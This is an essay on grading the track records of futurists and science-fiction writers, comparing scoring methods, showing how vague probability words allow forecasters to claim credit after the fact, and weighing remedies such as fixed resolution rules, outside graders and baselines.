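Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a fairly kind verdict on three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He chose them because they had thought a lot about the future but were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy. Arb, a research group, collected about a third of their nonfiction and graded the predictions in it, most of which were about events at least 30 years ahead. Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

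| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring ambiguous cases and near misses | Share right of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The software engineer Dan Luu, also writing in 2022, was much harsher. He graded people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that 7% of Kurzweil's predictions (four of 59) had come true, as had 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's and 10% of the business writer Patrick Dixon's. Several others on the list made predictions too vague to score.

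Part of the difference comes from the choice of people. Luu accepts that the three science-fiction writers did better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list, even under stricter rules. But the rules also differ in several ways.

Arb gave full marks to a prediction that people "may well" use the computer's power to foster creativity to the full. Luu refuses to grade statements that something "may" happen, because no outcome could make them false. Luu also counts near misses as wrong, while Karnofsky leaves them out of the calculation.

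Luu reads each prediction as written, so a prediction with one false part is false. If a prediction has four independent parts, each with a 70% chance of being right, all four will be right only 24% of the time, though grading part by part would give an average score of 70%. One reader regraded some of Kurzweil's predictions and put the success rate at 10% to 20%, where Armstrong had found 50% or more. The reader attributed the difference mainly to Armstrong giving credit to predictions that were mostly right.

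Karnofsky and Luu also combine graders' opinions differently. Karnofsky relies on the pooled votes for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, and about 12% of those votes were "true". Luu objects that this is a share of votes, not of predictions. Averaging the votes on each statement and rounding to the nearest grade makes only three of the 105 statements "true". Luu's objection is right, but averaging has its own bias, because it pulls grades away from both ends of the scale. Only 32 statements averaged close to "false", though about half of all votes were "false".

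Neither verdict shows whether these people had foresight, because neither has a baseline, as Karnofsky acknowledges. Arb tried to supply one by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (no trend pointed to it). On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov was right 48% of the time, Clarke 58% and Heinlein 6%. These ratings suggest that Asimov and Clarke did more than predict the obvious, but the raters were guessing, decades later, what had seemed obvious when the predictions were made.

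In Luu's examples, Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as no giant economic collapse. Heinlein wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it. A grader who scores the two separately will mark one of them correct.

Karnofsky treats overconfidence as a separate fault from a lack of insight. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, got about 45% of its forecasts right but presented them with great confidence. If we take that confidence as 95%, the average log penalty is 1.67, compared with 0.69 for assigning 50% to every forecast. The book might still be useful as a source of ideas, but the penalty matters when choosing whose probabilities to trust.

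### What does "likely" mean?

A forecaster can also gain by using words instead of probabilities. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet allies was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent later proposed giving each such phrase a fixed numerical range.

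Later studies found the same problem among ordinary readers. In a 2018 survey of more than 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, the probabilities people assigned to "real possibility" ranged from about 20% to 80%. David Budescu and colleagues studied how people read sentences from the United Nations climate panel, which uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. Readers took the phrase to mean something much less certain, even when they could look up the definition, but printing the numbers beside the words reduced the misunderstanding.

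A forecaster who uses an undefined phrase can choose the number after the outcome is known. Someone who wrote "a serious possibility" can claim to have meant 80% if the event happens and 20% if it doesn't. Either claim earns a Brier score of 0.04, which would be an excellent average for an honest forecaster.

Fixed ranges prevent this, but they discard information. In 2018 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from the geopolitical tournament that identified the superforecasters. They rounded the probabilities into categories like those that common phrases express, including the ones American intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and this did not depend on the scoring rule or on extreme probabilities. The analysts' "likely" covers 55% to 80%, and replacing a well-founded 78% with the middle of that range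 worsens the Brier score by 0.011 on average. Numbers can therefore carry information that words lose, and a scorer can always round them later. But most of the questions were short-range, so the study doesn't show that anyone can usefully distinguish 3% from 5% for an event in 2100.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Fixed resolution rules** prevent forecasters from choosing what a prediction meant afterwards. They can also make a question test the wrong thing, as the forecasting researcher David Manheim has warned. One tournament question asked whether there would be a violent confrontation between China and a neighbor in the South China Sea. The question writers had military aggression in mind, but their rule required only a death in a clash between countries. The question resolved yes because a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Barbara Mellers, one of the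 tournament's organizers, thought this reflected how hard life is to predict. Manheim blames the question, which seems right, because even a perfect understanding of Chinese military policy would have given a forecaster no advantage.

Looser wording creates a different problem, because forecasters can disagree about what the question means. In an early COVID-19 question, forecasters had to predict how many cases Johns Hopkins University would have "reported/estimated" by March 2021. Because testing was limited, the reported and estimated totals were far apart, and forecasters spent time arguing over which one would count. A question writer can reduce both problems by asking several narrow questions about the same concern, such as naval clashes, deaths among soldiers and seizures of islands. But each added question takes more of the forecasters' time, and the answers will be closely related.

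**Outside graders** remove the forecaster's own interest in the result. Kurzweil gave himself 86%, while volunteers gave him 42% and 30%, which shows how much that interest can matter. But grading is slow, and graders make mistakes about technology they don't follow. Arb offered $5 for each spreadsheet cell that a reader showed to be wrong, which is a cheap way to catch such errors. Hiding the forecaster's name and mixing in other people's predictions would guard against bias for or against a famous person, though many graders would recognize a famous prediction.

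**Expert panels** can decide cases that a written rule doesn't cover. One forecasting contest asked whether Democrats would win a majority in the US Senate, which it defined as at least 51 seats. They won 50 and took control through the vice president's vote. The contest's rules sent disputed questions to at least three outsiders who knew neither the organizers' hypotheses nor the participants' identities, and the answer stayed "no". With a panel, forecasters must predict the panel's judgment as well as the event, and the panel for a question about 2050 has not yet been appointed.

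Platforms can also cancel an ambiguous question, but then forecasters get no feedback. Some markets let traders bet that a question will prove invalid, and others can resolve a question to a probability. If rain stops a baseball game, for instance, the market could pay out according to how often the leading team wins from that position.

**Question sets chosen by others** stop forecasters from filling a record with easy wins. Caplan's unbeaten betting record, for example, owes much to his skill at finding people who make extreme claims. Self-chosen lists also hide the predictions that people considered but left out. In 2018, Brooks nearly predicted that Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200, but sensibly decided against it because he lacked expertise. A fair test should allow this. A scorer can let forecasters pass on a question by giving them the baseline's probability, so they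 neither gain nor lose by passing. But other people's questions may miss what a forecaster knows best. For example, few question writers in 2018 would have thought to ask about chatbots.

**Baselines** show how hard a prediction was, if someone records them when the prediction is made. Forecasters can provide a simple baseline by saying which of their own predictions are bold. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked ten predictions about AI, two in each of five areas. In each area, the forecaster had given one task about an 80% chance and a harder one about 20%, so readers can see which successes would be surprising, at least to the forecaster. AI models did much of the checking, which saved human effort.

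Other people's probabilities are a better baseline, because forecasters may misjudge how surprising their own views are. After Armstrong's first results, a reader suggested asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's next predictions they agreed with, then comparing their record with his ten years later. Another reader remembered doing something similar in high school, marking agreement or disagreement beside each prediction in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* when it came out, and hoped to find the book.
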